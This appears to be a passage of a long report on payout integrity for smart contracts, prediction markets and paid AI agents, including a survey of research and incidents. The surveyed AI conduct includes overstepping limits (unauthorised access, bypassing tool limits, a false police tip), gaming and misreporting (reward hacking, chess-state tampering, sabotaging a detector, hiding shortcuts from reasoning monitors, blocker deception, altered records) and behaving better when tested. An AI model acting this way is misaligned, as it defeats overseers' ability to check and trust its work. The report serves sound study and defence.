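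Anyone who can pause withdrawals can also trap honest users' money, and so can a thief who steals that person's keys. Some projects let a small group pause the contract quickly but require a slower process to change its code. The delay gives users time to leave if they dislike the change, but it also holds up urgent repairs.

Prediction markets can have a similar override. Polymarket's published code for connecting its markets to UMA lets administrators flag a question and, after a safety period, enter the result themselves. They have to act before the result becomes final. Bettors therefore depend on both UMA's voters and the administrators' judgement about when to intervene.

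If the money has already left, a blockchain's operators can sometimes agree to undo the payment. Cronos did this after the Tectonic attack, which also erased nearly two hours of everyone's transactions. Ethereum used a narrower method in 2016, after an attacker drained an investment fund called The DAO. Most of the network adopted new software that moved the fund's money to a contract from which investors could withdraw it, and left other transactions alone. Those who objected kept running the old software, and their version still exists as Ethereum Classic. More recently, Gnosis Chain changed its software to recover $9 million lost in a hack of the exchange Balancer (linked from DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*).

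Such a reversal is practical only when enough operators agree to it. It shows users that a payment is final only as long as those operators want it to be. A bettor who lost $100 because of a false temperature reading has little hope of persuading them.

### Freezing tokens at their issuer

Some issuers can freeze their tokens at any address, which stops the holder from moving them. Circle, which issues USDC, and Tether, which issues the largest dollar-tracking token, can both do this. Tether can also destroy frozen tokens and issue replacements to someone else. Ether and bitcoin have no issuer, so if a thief exchanges stolen USDC for ether, Circle cannot freeze the proceeds. Circle could have frozen the USDC taken from Ostium only until the attacker exchanged it.

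Even a platform with no administrator may hold most of its users' money in a token that one company can freeze. That company has to decide whose request to act on, often before a court has heard from both sides. Waiting for a court order gives the thief time to move the money, but acting on the platform's claim alone may freeze the funds of someone who did nothing wrong.

Freezing the payouts is especially awkward after a false resolution because most of the people paid may be innocent. Some of the winners in the Paris temperature markets, for example, may have been innocent.

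### Negotiating a return

A platform can offer to let an attacker keep part of the money as a "bounty" if they return the rest. The attacker then has most of the bargaining power, particularly if they are anonymous. TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* (2025) describes a settlement with Mango's token holders under which Eisenberg kept about $47 million, roughly two-fifths of the total. By comparison, the block builder in the Makina case kept 10%.

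By voting for the settlement, Mango's token holders also promised not to pursue a criminal investigation, but they could not make that promise for the government. Cointelegraph's *CFTC files suit against Avraham Eisenberg for market manipulation in Mango exploit* reports that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, sued Eisenberg, who had presented his share as a bug bounty. Mango Labs, a company connected with the platform, sued for the $47 million, and Decrypt's *Mango Markets Attacker Urges Court to Let Him Keep Hacked Funds* reports that Eisenberg's lawyers opposed the claim. Mango Labs argued that the settlement did not bind it because the token holders had agreed under duress.

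Victims of a wrong payout may agree to let the attacker keep part of the money as a bounty in exchange for returning the rest. If courts refuse to enforce these settlements, victims will find it easier to recover the bounty, but later attackers will have less reason to return anything. If courts enforce them, attackers can expect to keep part of what they steal.

### Compensating users

Whoever controls a platform's treasury can use it to repay users, and an outside backer can help, as the Hedera Foundation did for Bonzo. Users then don't have to wait until the attacker is caught, but they depend on a company or foundation having the money and choosing to spend it.

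Correcting a wrongly resolved bet is expensive. Suppose a market has 100,000 claims on "yes" and as many on "no", backed by $100,000. If the market wrongly resolves to "yes", the "yes" side receives the full $100,000, and paying the "no" side what it should have won takes another $100,000. Refunding only what the "no" bettors paid would take $60,000 if they bought at 60 cents per claim, but someone would still have to provide the money. UMA's typical $750 bond would cover about 1% of that refund.

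Polymarket refused to refund bettors after the minerals vote, saying the market itself had not failed. That position makes sense for a company that doesn't want to guarantee UMA's decisions, but it leaves bettors with the risk of an error by voters they did not choose. Some designs for AI agents would instead collect money in advance for an insurance fund.

### The prosecution of Avraham Eisenberg

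According to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), the US Department of Justice charged Eisenberg on 9 January 2023, about three months after he borrowed against the inflated price of MNGO. In April 2024 a Manhattan jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities market manipulation and wire fraud (fraud by electronic communication). The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, described the case as the department's first about open-market manipulation of cryptocurrency.

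Lawyers for the trader in the Mango Markets case appeared ready to argue that whatever a marketplace's software allows is permitted, a view known as "code is law", according to Axios' *Crypto trader disputes talk of manipulation in Mango Markets case* (2024). He called his trades a legal strategy. The jury convicted him on three counts, but the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, overturned all three convictions on 23 May 2025.

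The judge vacated the two commodities convictions because Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico and the prosecutors had not proved a sufficient connection with the New York district that tried him. The judge did not find that the trades were lawful. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted that the Justice Department would have to decide whether to prosecute him again on those charges.

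The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the evidence did not show that he had made a false representation to Mango Markets. Prosecutors had argued that by using the platform's "borrow" function, he implied that his collateral was valuable and that he would repay. According to DL News, the judge answered that Mango had no terms of service and had not required users to promise repayment. The function could just as easily have been labeled "access collateral". Eisenberg had not misstated the value of his collateral either, since the platform measured it.

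This reasoning fits the way the attack worked. Mango's oracle reported real prices, but the platform interpreted them incorrectly. The judge did not consider this equivalent to making a false statement to the platform.

The prosecutors appealed, and in a brief filed on 22 December 2025 they argued that the judge had ignored evidence. They wrote that the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay, and that under Mango's user guide, borrowers had to pay interest and keep a "Health Ratio" above zero until they had repaid. They also pointed out that people commit fraud without written contracts, and that banks use software to approve loans too. They argued that Mango's program was still under human control, because people could change or pause it and did so in response to Eisenberg's trades.

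The user guide matters because the judge relied on the absence of any stated obligation. A defender of the ruling could reply that the ratio only describes when the program may seize a borrower's collateral, which is different from a promise to repay. The appeal appears to be undecided.

Even if the acquittal stands, it would not establish that "code is law". US courts have generally required four things for price manipulation: the defendant could influence the price, the defendant intended to do so, an artificial price existed, and the defendant caused it. None of these requires a lie to the lending platform. Eisenberg also bought MNGO on other exchanges, and whether those purchases were legal doesn't depend only on whether Mango's code allowed the loan. The opposing view is that buying a token openly, at prices sellers accept, is ordinary trading, and that a platform that lends against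 a thinly traded token has chosen to take the risk.

Open-market manipulation is hard to prosecute, according to WilmerHale, because it consists only of trades, with no fraudulent statement. Prosecutors have therefore tried to treat the conduct itself as an implied misrepresentation. A platform could make their task easier by publishing terms that forbid manipulation and require repayment, but its users would then have a conventional legal agreement in addition to the code.

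A second Manhattan judge has since reasoned similarly in a case that did not involve an oracle. On 16 November 2026, Jessica Clarke acquitted Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, two brothers accused of exploiting a software bug to take $25 million from other traders on Ethereum in 12 seconds. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, she found no material misrepresentation and noted that the trades "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct". She stressed that she was not deciding whether the conduct was right, or whether it broke laws that the prosecutors had not charged.

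Exploiting a flaw in a program can still lead to a conviction. A Manhattan jury took about two hours to convict a cybersecurity consultant of fraud and money laundering over the theft of more than $53 million from the exchange Uranium Finance, according to Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist*. Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told* reports that his lawyer opened by questioning whether prosecutors could prove who had been at the keyboard. If the defence rested mainly on that, the verdict is weak evidence of whether the code permitted the withdrawals.

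### The French order to block Polymarket

A regulator can act without proving who corrupted a particular report. On 16 July 2026 the president of France's gambling regulator, ANJ, ordered internet providers to block Polymarket's website. Polymarket had stopped accepting trades from France in November 2024, after ANJ sent it a formal notice, but ANJ found that users were getting around the restriction.

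The legal ground for the order was France's ban on promoting unlicensed gambling, which carries fines of up to €100,000. ANJ argued that a homepage showing live odds broke this ban, and it counted 578,751 visits from France in June. Its notice also cited the suspected tampering in Paris, but the order did not depend on proving it. Boursorama's *Paris sur la météo, les guerres, la politique* (2026) mentions accusations in several countries that the platform encourages insider dealing and might tempt people to start fires to win bets.

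In its reply of 22 July, Polymarket (2026) objected that the block mostly affected people who came to read the odds and could not trade. It also denied being a gambling operator, because its users trade with each other rather than with the company. That addresses the complaint that a bookmaker profits when customers lose, but not ANJ's complaint about missing identity checks, which applies whether the contract is legally a bet or a financial instrument.

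On 21 August Polymarket announced that it had gone to court in France. *Polymarket attaque son blocage en France et relance le bras de fer* (24matins, 2026) reports that the company did not specify the type of legal action, while *Polymarket challenges French gambling regulator’s blocking action* (Dawson, 2026) describes a petition against the block. There appears to be no ruling yet.

The order applies to a website, and the contracts on the blockchain keep running. 24matins notes that users can get around the block by changing a setting or using a VPN, a service that hides their location. The block may reduce the number of new bettors, but it doesn't repay those who lost money betting on the Paris temperature. ANJ has suggested that it might accept identity and location checks early enough to keep people in France off the service. Those checks would make Polymarket responsible for deciding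 who may use contracts that are otherwise open to anyone.

### Who answers for an AI agent

Suppose the river contractor's AI agent falsifies the pollution reading without being told to. The contractor operates the agent, another company developed it, and the town is the sponsor. Under existing law, courts generally look for a person or company to hold responsible, because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be sued.

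Contract law attributes a program's actions first to its operator. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, lets programs form contracts even when no human reviews what they do. Its official commentary treats such a program as a tool of the person who uses it. Similarly, the United Nations' Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system to take that action, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. The Model Law is a template that binds nobody until a country enacts it.

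A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia applied the same idea in 2024, after an Air Canada chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a discount. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay, rejecting its suggestion that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. That year, CFTC staff also reminded the firms they regulate that they must comply with the law when they use AI, including systems supplied by others. Those firms do not usually include anonymous traders on public blockchains.

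A California law in force since January 2026 prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to prove the rest of the case, including that the defendant's conduct caused the harm. If the town had deployed the agent itself, the rule would also apply to the town as a user.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A developer can be liable without fault if a defect injures someone, damages private property or destroys personal data. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help the town recover its $100,000. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability, which would have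 made fault easier to prove.

Fraud and manipulation are harder to attribute because they require intent or knowledge. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered whose knowledge counts when a program makes a trade. A fault had cut off the Quoine exchange's trading program from outside prices, and the trading firm B2C2's software sold ether on the exchange at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades. When B2C2 sued, Quoine argued that B2C2 had taken advantage of an obvious mistake. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known from writing the program until the trades took place, and ruled against Quoine, whose terms made completed trades irreversible.

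The court's test covered deterministic programs, which do what their programmer specified. The court did not decide whose knowledge counts when an AI system chooses an action that neither its developer nor its operator foresaw.

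## How AI agents behave when scored on a result

If the river contractor left the job to an AI agent, the agent might find it easier to falsify the gauge than to clean the water. AI developers and outside testers have seen models face similar choices, mostly in programming and computer security, where the agent earns a score instead of money. When a model gets a high score without doing the intended task, they call it reward hacking, which covers both gaming and tampering. The evidence comes from training experiments, tests and a small number of incidents on real systems.

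### Learning to cheat the grader

Developers train coding agents partly on tasks that a program grades, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. The grader acts much like an oracle in a contract, because if a model finds a way to pass without solving the problem, training still rewards that behaviour.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat on its training tasks in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). The researchers described ways to cheat on programming tasks to a model, then trained it on real coding tasks from Claude's development that they knew were open to such cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* reports that it hid its intentions,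 cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety tools. In one test, the researchers asked it to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, and in 12% of attempts it tried to make the program less effective.

The researchers supplied the methods of cheating and picked the vulnerable tasks, so the 12% is not an estimate for ordinary products. They found a partial remedy. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

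Penalizing shortcuts can teach a model not to mention them. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can search this text for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

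Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and didn't mention 112 of them. If the total rose by 26%, as the suspicious features did, there would be 1,260 at the end, 459 of them unmentioned. A monitor that counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would show a fall from 888 to 801, although the total had risen.

Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the decline. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so its figures do not describe Argon. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored higher than all current models on a test of how well models control what they write in their reasoning.

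These experiments show what grading can teach an agent, but they don't measure how many agents on the market have learned it. Still, a business that kept retraining its agent on which jobs had paid out would be using the oracle as its grader, so any undetected tampering would count as success. If the business also punished the agent for mentioning tampering, the agent could learn to tamper without mentioning it.

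### Tests with a shortcut left open

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 39 of 128 test runs (30%) on a set of AI research tasks with numerical scores, and in 8 of 1,087 (0.7%) on a broader set of mostly software tasks. METR thought the gap arose partly because the model could usually see the whole scoring program in the research tasks but not in the others. Smart contracts generally make their payment rules public, so the situation of an agent paid by one is closer to that of o3 in the research tasks.

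The o3 model also did not seem to misunderstand what people wanted. When METR described this kind of behaviour and asked whether it fitted the user's intentions, its answer was no all ten times.

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a much stronger program that they could not beat honestly. Ward (2026) recounts in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that o3 interfered with the game's software in 88% of its runs and never won a normal game. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried to do this in 36% of 123 runs. Changing the stored board position is tampering in the strict sense, since the record of the game no longer reflects the moves.

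An agent in that position is like the river contractor in the last week of the season, whose honest work has already failed. The 88% is therefore weak evidence of what o3 would do on a job it could finish. It is more useful for predicting what happens when a sponsor sets an unreachable target, which the sponsor may not know in advance.

ODCV-Bench, a set of 40 simulated workplace scenarios, comes closer to paid work. In each one, the agent has a performance target and a rule or safety constraint that makes the target harder to reach. Of the 12 models in the original study, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview broke the constraints most often, in 71.4% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model released in the same month, broke them least often, in 1.3%. The study is therefore poor evidence for the suggestion in Intelligibberish's *Gemini Leads AI Models in Violating Safety Constraints* (2026) that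 greater capability may make the problem worse. Differences in training seem to matter at least as much as differences in capability.

More recent results from OpenAI are similar. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an OpenAI test of whether a model goes beyond its assigned scope when a security task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards that OpenAI adds to its products, did so 48.2% of the time, and the later GPT-6 Astra did so 0.0% of the time. OpenAI also wrote that Astra never tried to get around a refusal by an automatic reviewer, even when testers had deliberately made the reviewer easy to evade and the model could not otherwise finish the task. METR had earlier investigated a similar case, in which agents with an impossible task looked for a way around it and ended up collaborating on an unauthorised message board.

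Critics dispute what the fall from 48.2% to zero means. According to *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, Astra wrote about only pretending to be aligned in 3.4% of the runs that OpenAI counted as correct in the same test. That was 6.8% of the runs in which it reasoned about how OpenAI would grade it. These figures suggest that Astra thought about grading in about half of the correct runs. A model can think about its grader and still behave well for other reasons, but a sponsor would want to know what it does when it believes nobody is grading.

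### Taking the agent's word that it has finished

If a sponsor pays when the agent says the work is done, the agent is the data source, and often the feeder too. The agent can then give the contract misleading data just by leaving out a problem, without inventing anything.

OpenAI tested for such omissions before it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. In two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra had. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this behaviour "blocker deception". But according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

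Suppose a town hires an agent to analyse a season of river pollution readings, and the file for August, the dirtiest month, is missing. The agent could average the remaining months and report that it had finished. The town would then pay for an analysis that left out the worst month, even if every number in it was correct. The Codex result suggests that instructions can reduce this risk. However, the agent's operator usually writes the instructions, and the operator receives the payment while the sponsor, here the town, bears the loss.

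A post called *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a more deliberate omission in an agent built from an official Google tutorial. When a tool returned an unexpected answer, Gemini 3 acknowledged in its reasoning that a rule applied and that it could comply by declining to answer. It broke the rule anyway and concealed this from the user. A reader objected that the prompt was unclear about what the tool should return, so some of the apparent violations might have been reasonable readings of the instructions. This explains the broken rule better than the concealment, because an agent that thought it was following the rule would have had little reason to hide what it had done.

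Some tests give the agent an explicit way to report failure. One task in *Why do models task game* is to make a page load in under 150 milliseconds. The agent should mark its work as ready for review if it succeeds, or undo its changes and leave the work as a draft if it fails. The prompt adds that the target should be achievable and that an agent still over the limit has most likely taken a wrong approach, which puts pressure on the agent to claim success.

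Agents may also alter the evidence that a sponsor would use to check such a claim. In case studies of simulated workplaces that Anthropic published on its Alignment Science Blog in 2026, agents altered records, hid a change to a program and mislabelled a transcript. In some, the model disobeyed the user's instructions in pursuit of its own aims, such as protecting another model. The case studies show that an agent's records can be false, but they do not measure how often this happens in ordinary work.

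### Incidents on real systems

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the actions into four groups: Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that should have required permission or payment, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

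The case most like paid work arose during an Anthropic researcher's statistics project rather than a test. Claude Mythos 5 got data it needed from a state agency's database without paying the required fee, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The researcher presumably got a correct answer, so an oracle that checked only the answer would have approved payment for the work, and the agency would have lost its fee.

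The false tip came from an automated test in which Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen pages of live websites. The instructions forbade creating accounts, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a message that began "I may have information regarding this case". It claimed to remember someone who matched the description, but the page contained no description.

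The message ended up as spam, and no investigator received it. Anthropic believes the model was producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. If so, the incident is weak evidence about deliberate tampering, but it shows another risk for oracles that accept reports from the public, because a bond would not necessarily deter a model that treats its report as a sample.

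Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Polymarket users have two hours to dispute a proposed answer, so a company that logs everything its agent does may still notice a false report long after a contract has paid out on it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for a more serious kind of incident, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search covered about 481 million transcripts, the logs of what Anthropic's models did in training, tests and other work. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found four such incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about.

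The search found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, but in most of those transcripts the model had no outside system to break into. A better denominator would be the number of runs in which Claude had both a reason and an opportunity to go too far. All four incidents occurred in security exercises from one supplier, which had connected the models to the internet by mistake. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four, so the count also depends on where the company looks.

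The UK government's AI Security Institute observed a much higher rate in a small set of runs. It asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual security safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer turns on internet access by default in these tests.

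Automated monitoring of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, found that it circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. These figures come from *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about the model. A long job can take hundreds of responses. If each response independently had a 0.01% chance of circumventing a restriction, a job with 500 responses would have about a 5% chance of at least one circumvention. Circumventions probably cluster in jobs where something blocks the agent, so the chance would be lower on easy jobs and higher on hard ones.

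Money does not appear to have motivated the models in any of these cases. Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to persistence, meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot finish a task. In a risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model had dangerous goals of its own, but that it had seen the model willing to take misaligned actions to complete its work. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* again named a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, along with motivated reasoning.

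None of these incidents involved an agent that corrupted an oracle to collect a payment, but persistence at a task could also lead an agent to corrupt one. An agent whose task was to get the river's reading below the agreed level would have a reason to interfere with the gauge, whether or not it had a stake in who received the $100,000.

### Skill at finding faults in contracts

An agent could also try to corrupt a payout by looking for an error in the contract. In *CyberChainBench*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 541 past attacks on smart contracts, 23% of which involved price manipulation. The agents worked on isolated copies of the blockchains, so they could not affect live contracts. The best one, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, scored 37.5% at identifying the flaw. When the researchers told it the flaw's location and type, it captured on average 43.7% of what the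 original attacker had made, at a cost of $2.39 per case.

The same agent repaired only 23.4% of the contracts without blocking legitimate transactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's repairs stopped the attack in 98.9% of cases but kept the contract working in 1.1%, so a sponsor who paid for each blocked attack would have paid almost entirely for broken contracts.

The models' training data may have included public write-ups of these attacks, which would mean the scores overstate how well the models would do on undiscovered flaws. But OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the scores probably understate what the best agents can do now.

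### Whether test behaviour carries over to paid work

A developer could fairly object that many of these results come from contrived situations. Testers choose impossible tasks, leave shortcuts open and switch off safeguards because they want to see failures. In the four incidents Anthropic found, Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access, so it may have believed that its actions could not affect anyone. A company that used the same model for ordinary bookkeeping might never see such behaviour.

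Tests can make a model look better than it is. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned about whether it was being tested. It generally complied more with safety expectations when it suspected it was, according to the news pages of Upstox, an Indian online stockbroker. Anthropic called the effect moderate and did not think it hid important problems. OpenAI's newer models may have the same tendency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than its predecessor.

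Both objections leave a sponsor with a risk. If a model behaves badly in tests because it treats them as simulations, it may do the same when it mistakes a real contract for one. A model that behaves well because the situation looks like a test may behave badly once it correctly identifies a contract as real. A sponsor generally can't tell which case applies, and the answer may differ between models.

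If a model never cheats in 300 independent runs, its true rate of cheating could still be as high as about 1%. An operator with 10,000 similar jobs might then see about 100 cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges more broadly that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

Paid work also differs from these tests in ways that could raise or lower the rate of tampering. METR, Palisade and OpenAI gave the models a goal or a score, but no payment or bond. A real job may last for weeks, which gives the agent time to try many approaches, but a human supervisor may stop it before it does any harm. To find out whether a bond deters the agent itself, researchers would have to give the same agent the same task with different bonds and compare how often it tampered.

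## Verifying work done by autonomous agents

Nobody has yet measured whether a bond deters an AI agent, so a sponsor needs a contract that works even if the bond fails to. Several recent designs, most of which start from escrow, try to provide one. They differ mainly in who or what decides that the work is done.

### Escrow released by an evaluator

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for paying agents on Ethereum. An ERC is a common format that lets smart contracts from different developers work together. A job under ERC-8183 has five steps.

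1. The sponsor describes the job, sets a deadline and names an evaluator, who will decide whether the work is acceptable.
2. The sponsor and the agent agree on a price, and the sponsor puts it in escrow.
3. The agent submits the work, usually as a hash or a link.
4. The evaluator approves the work, and the contract pays the agent, or rejects it, and the contract refunds the sponsor.
5. If the evaluator has not decided by the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund.

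The sponsor can't withdraw the money after step 2, which protects an agent that has started work. But an agent that delivers good work gets nothing if the evaluator never answers. The standard also lets the sponsor act as evaluator, and a sponsor who does so can receive the work and refuse to pay. Neither side can appeal. Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject anything, and recommend relying on reputation or stakes for valuable jobs.

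*SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) similarly argues that escrow reduces the need for the two parties to trust each other, but both must trust the evaluator, who might take a bribe or secretly belong to the agent's owner. A developer in the *ERC-8183* discussion thread suggested drawing evaluators at random from people who have posted a stake, and noted that the stake must exceed what an evaluator could gain from corruption. Oracle networks must meet the same condition when they set their feeders' bonds.

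The evaluator can also be a smart contract, which works well when the job is a computation. *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (2026) describes tests in which an agent had to compute the hash of a document of up to 41,976 bytes. The evaluating contract recomputed the hash itself, then accepted or rejected the answer without relying on anyone's judgment.

Recomputing a large job on a blockchain would cost too much, but a dispute about the result can be narrowed to a single step, which the contract can check. AgentChain's developers, who are building a network for paid computing, outline a method in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread. Each round divides the disputed part of the computation into eight pieces and finds the piece where the two sides first disagree. Eleven rounds are enough for a computation of 4 billion steps, because 8¹¹ is about 8.6 billion.

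Nobody can repeat a season on a river to check a contractor's work. If the town hired an engineer to evaluate the work and the engineer looked only at the gauge, the engineer would approve the work of a contractor who had altered the gauge. An evaluator raises the probability of detection (p in the deterrence model) only by using other evidence about the water.

ERC-8183 is still a draft, but developers have begun to use it. One participant in the *ERC-8183* thread welcomed the first production deployment they knew of, and the Docs.rs page for the software library *erc8183 0.5.0* lists a contract on the Monad blockchain's main network. It is unclear how much paid work passes through these contracts.

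### Identity, reviews and validation

Before hiring an unknown agent, a sponsor may want to know who runs it and how it has behaved. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes three public registries for this purpose. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a description of its services. The reputation registry stores clients' reviews, and the validation registry stores the results of independent checks on an agent's work.

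To use the validation registry, an agent's owner names a validator and supplies a link to the evidence. The validator might rerun the job, check a cryptographic proof or rely on an enclave, and then returns a score from 0 to 100. The specification, published by Ethereum Improvement Proposals, leaves the validators' rewards and penalties to whoever runs each checking system. Since the agent's owner chooses the validator, an escrow contract that pays based on these scores has to specify in advance whose scores count.

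ERC-8004's identity and reputation registries have been running on Ethereum since January 2026, but its validation registry, the part of the standard that bears most directly on whether an agent did its job, is only a specification. Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, a guide from the infrastructure company Alchemy, reported in September that the developers had withdrawn the validation registry for rework.

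Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined the two working registries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description and at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
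| Rated agents with no valid reviews once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

They also estimated that fabricating or destroying a reputation typically cost less than six cents. A town that accepted a smaller bond from the river contractor because of these reviews would be relying on a reputation that the contractor could replace for a few cents. Singh points out that an owner can also sell an agent's identity along with its history. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) concludes that such registries do not make trust unnecessary.

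### AI judges

An automated contract can't compute whether a market report is thorough or a translation reads well. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper about markets in which AI agents hire each other, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect contracts for such work to need an AI judge. The judge would receive the finished work and the contract's terms, which might include limits on the data or computing power the agent could use. It would then pass or fail the work, and the contract would pay accordingly.

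Tomašev and colleagues say the judge acts as an oracle. The contract cannot check the judge's verdict, just as it cannot check a reported temperature. They write that judges must be protected from manipulation, and that independent bodies should provide and strictly test them.

Another proposal is for an agent to post a bond before a high-stakes task and lose it if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence. If the overseer and the judge were the same model, or two models with the same weaknesses, an agent that deceived one would probably deceive the other, and so collect the payment and keep its bond.

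The paper doesn't measure how accurate the judges would be, but another study gives some idea. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) had three AI models decide whether agents had broken rules in simulated office and customer-service work. The majority verdict matched that of two human reviewers in 51 of 60 sampled cases, though the agents were not trying to mislead the judges.

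AI judges do worse when an agent's account of its work is misleading. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), researchers rewrote agents' explanations in 800 recorded runs of web tasks but left the actions unchanged, and false approvals by leading AI judges rose by up to 90%. More careful instructions and more computing time for the judge reduced false approvals but did not eliminate them. Agents can also learn to mislead judges during training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a model trained on an AI judge's verdicts that learned to include text that swayed judges in its favour.

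Both results suggest giving the judge evidence that the agent didn't write. A judge of the river contract could check the gauge's log and a laboratory's samples and ignore the contractor's summary. The judge would then be harder to persuade, but would still approve the job if someone had falsified the log.

Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. Developers in the *ERC-8183* thread tested an evaluator that consulted three AI models from different companies. Two models approved a piece of work, the third found too little evidence, and the evaluator rejected the work.

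Suppose each of three models wrongly rejects good work 10% of the time and wrongly accepts bad work equally often, and their errors are independent. If all three must approve, only 0.1% of bad work passes, but 27% of good work fails. With a majority rule, both error rates are 2.8%. In practice, the models' errors probably overlap because they learn from similar data, so bad work would pass more often under either rule.

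### Verifiable Agent Insurance

Hua and colleagues avoid judgement by covering only rules that a program can check. In their system, Verifiable Agent Insurance, the company that operates an agent sets aside money to pay users if the agent breaks a specific promise the company has made. For example, the operator of an email assistant might promise that the assistant will write only to people on an approved list.

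1. The operator records the rule and the payout in a smart contract and deposits a reserve. In one example, the payout is 0.1 ETH and the reserve 1 ETH.
2. Recording software logs each action the agent takes through its tools, along with any permission the user gives. After every entry it signs a hash of the log so far and sends it to the user. It also posts hashes to the blockchain at intervals.
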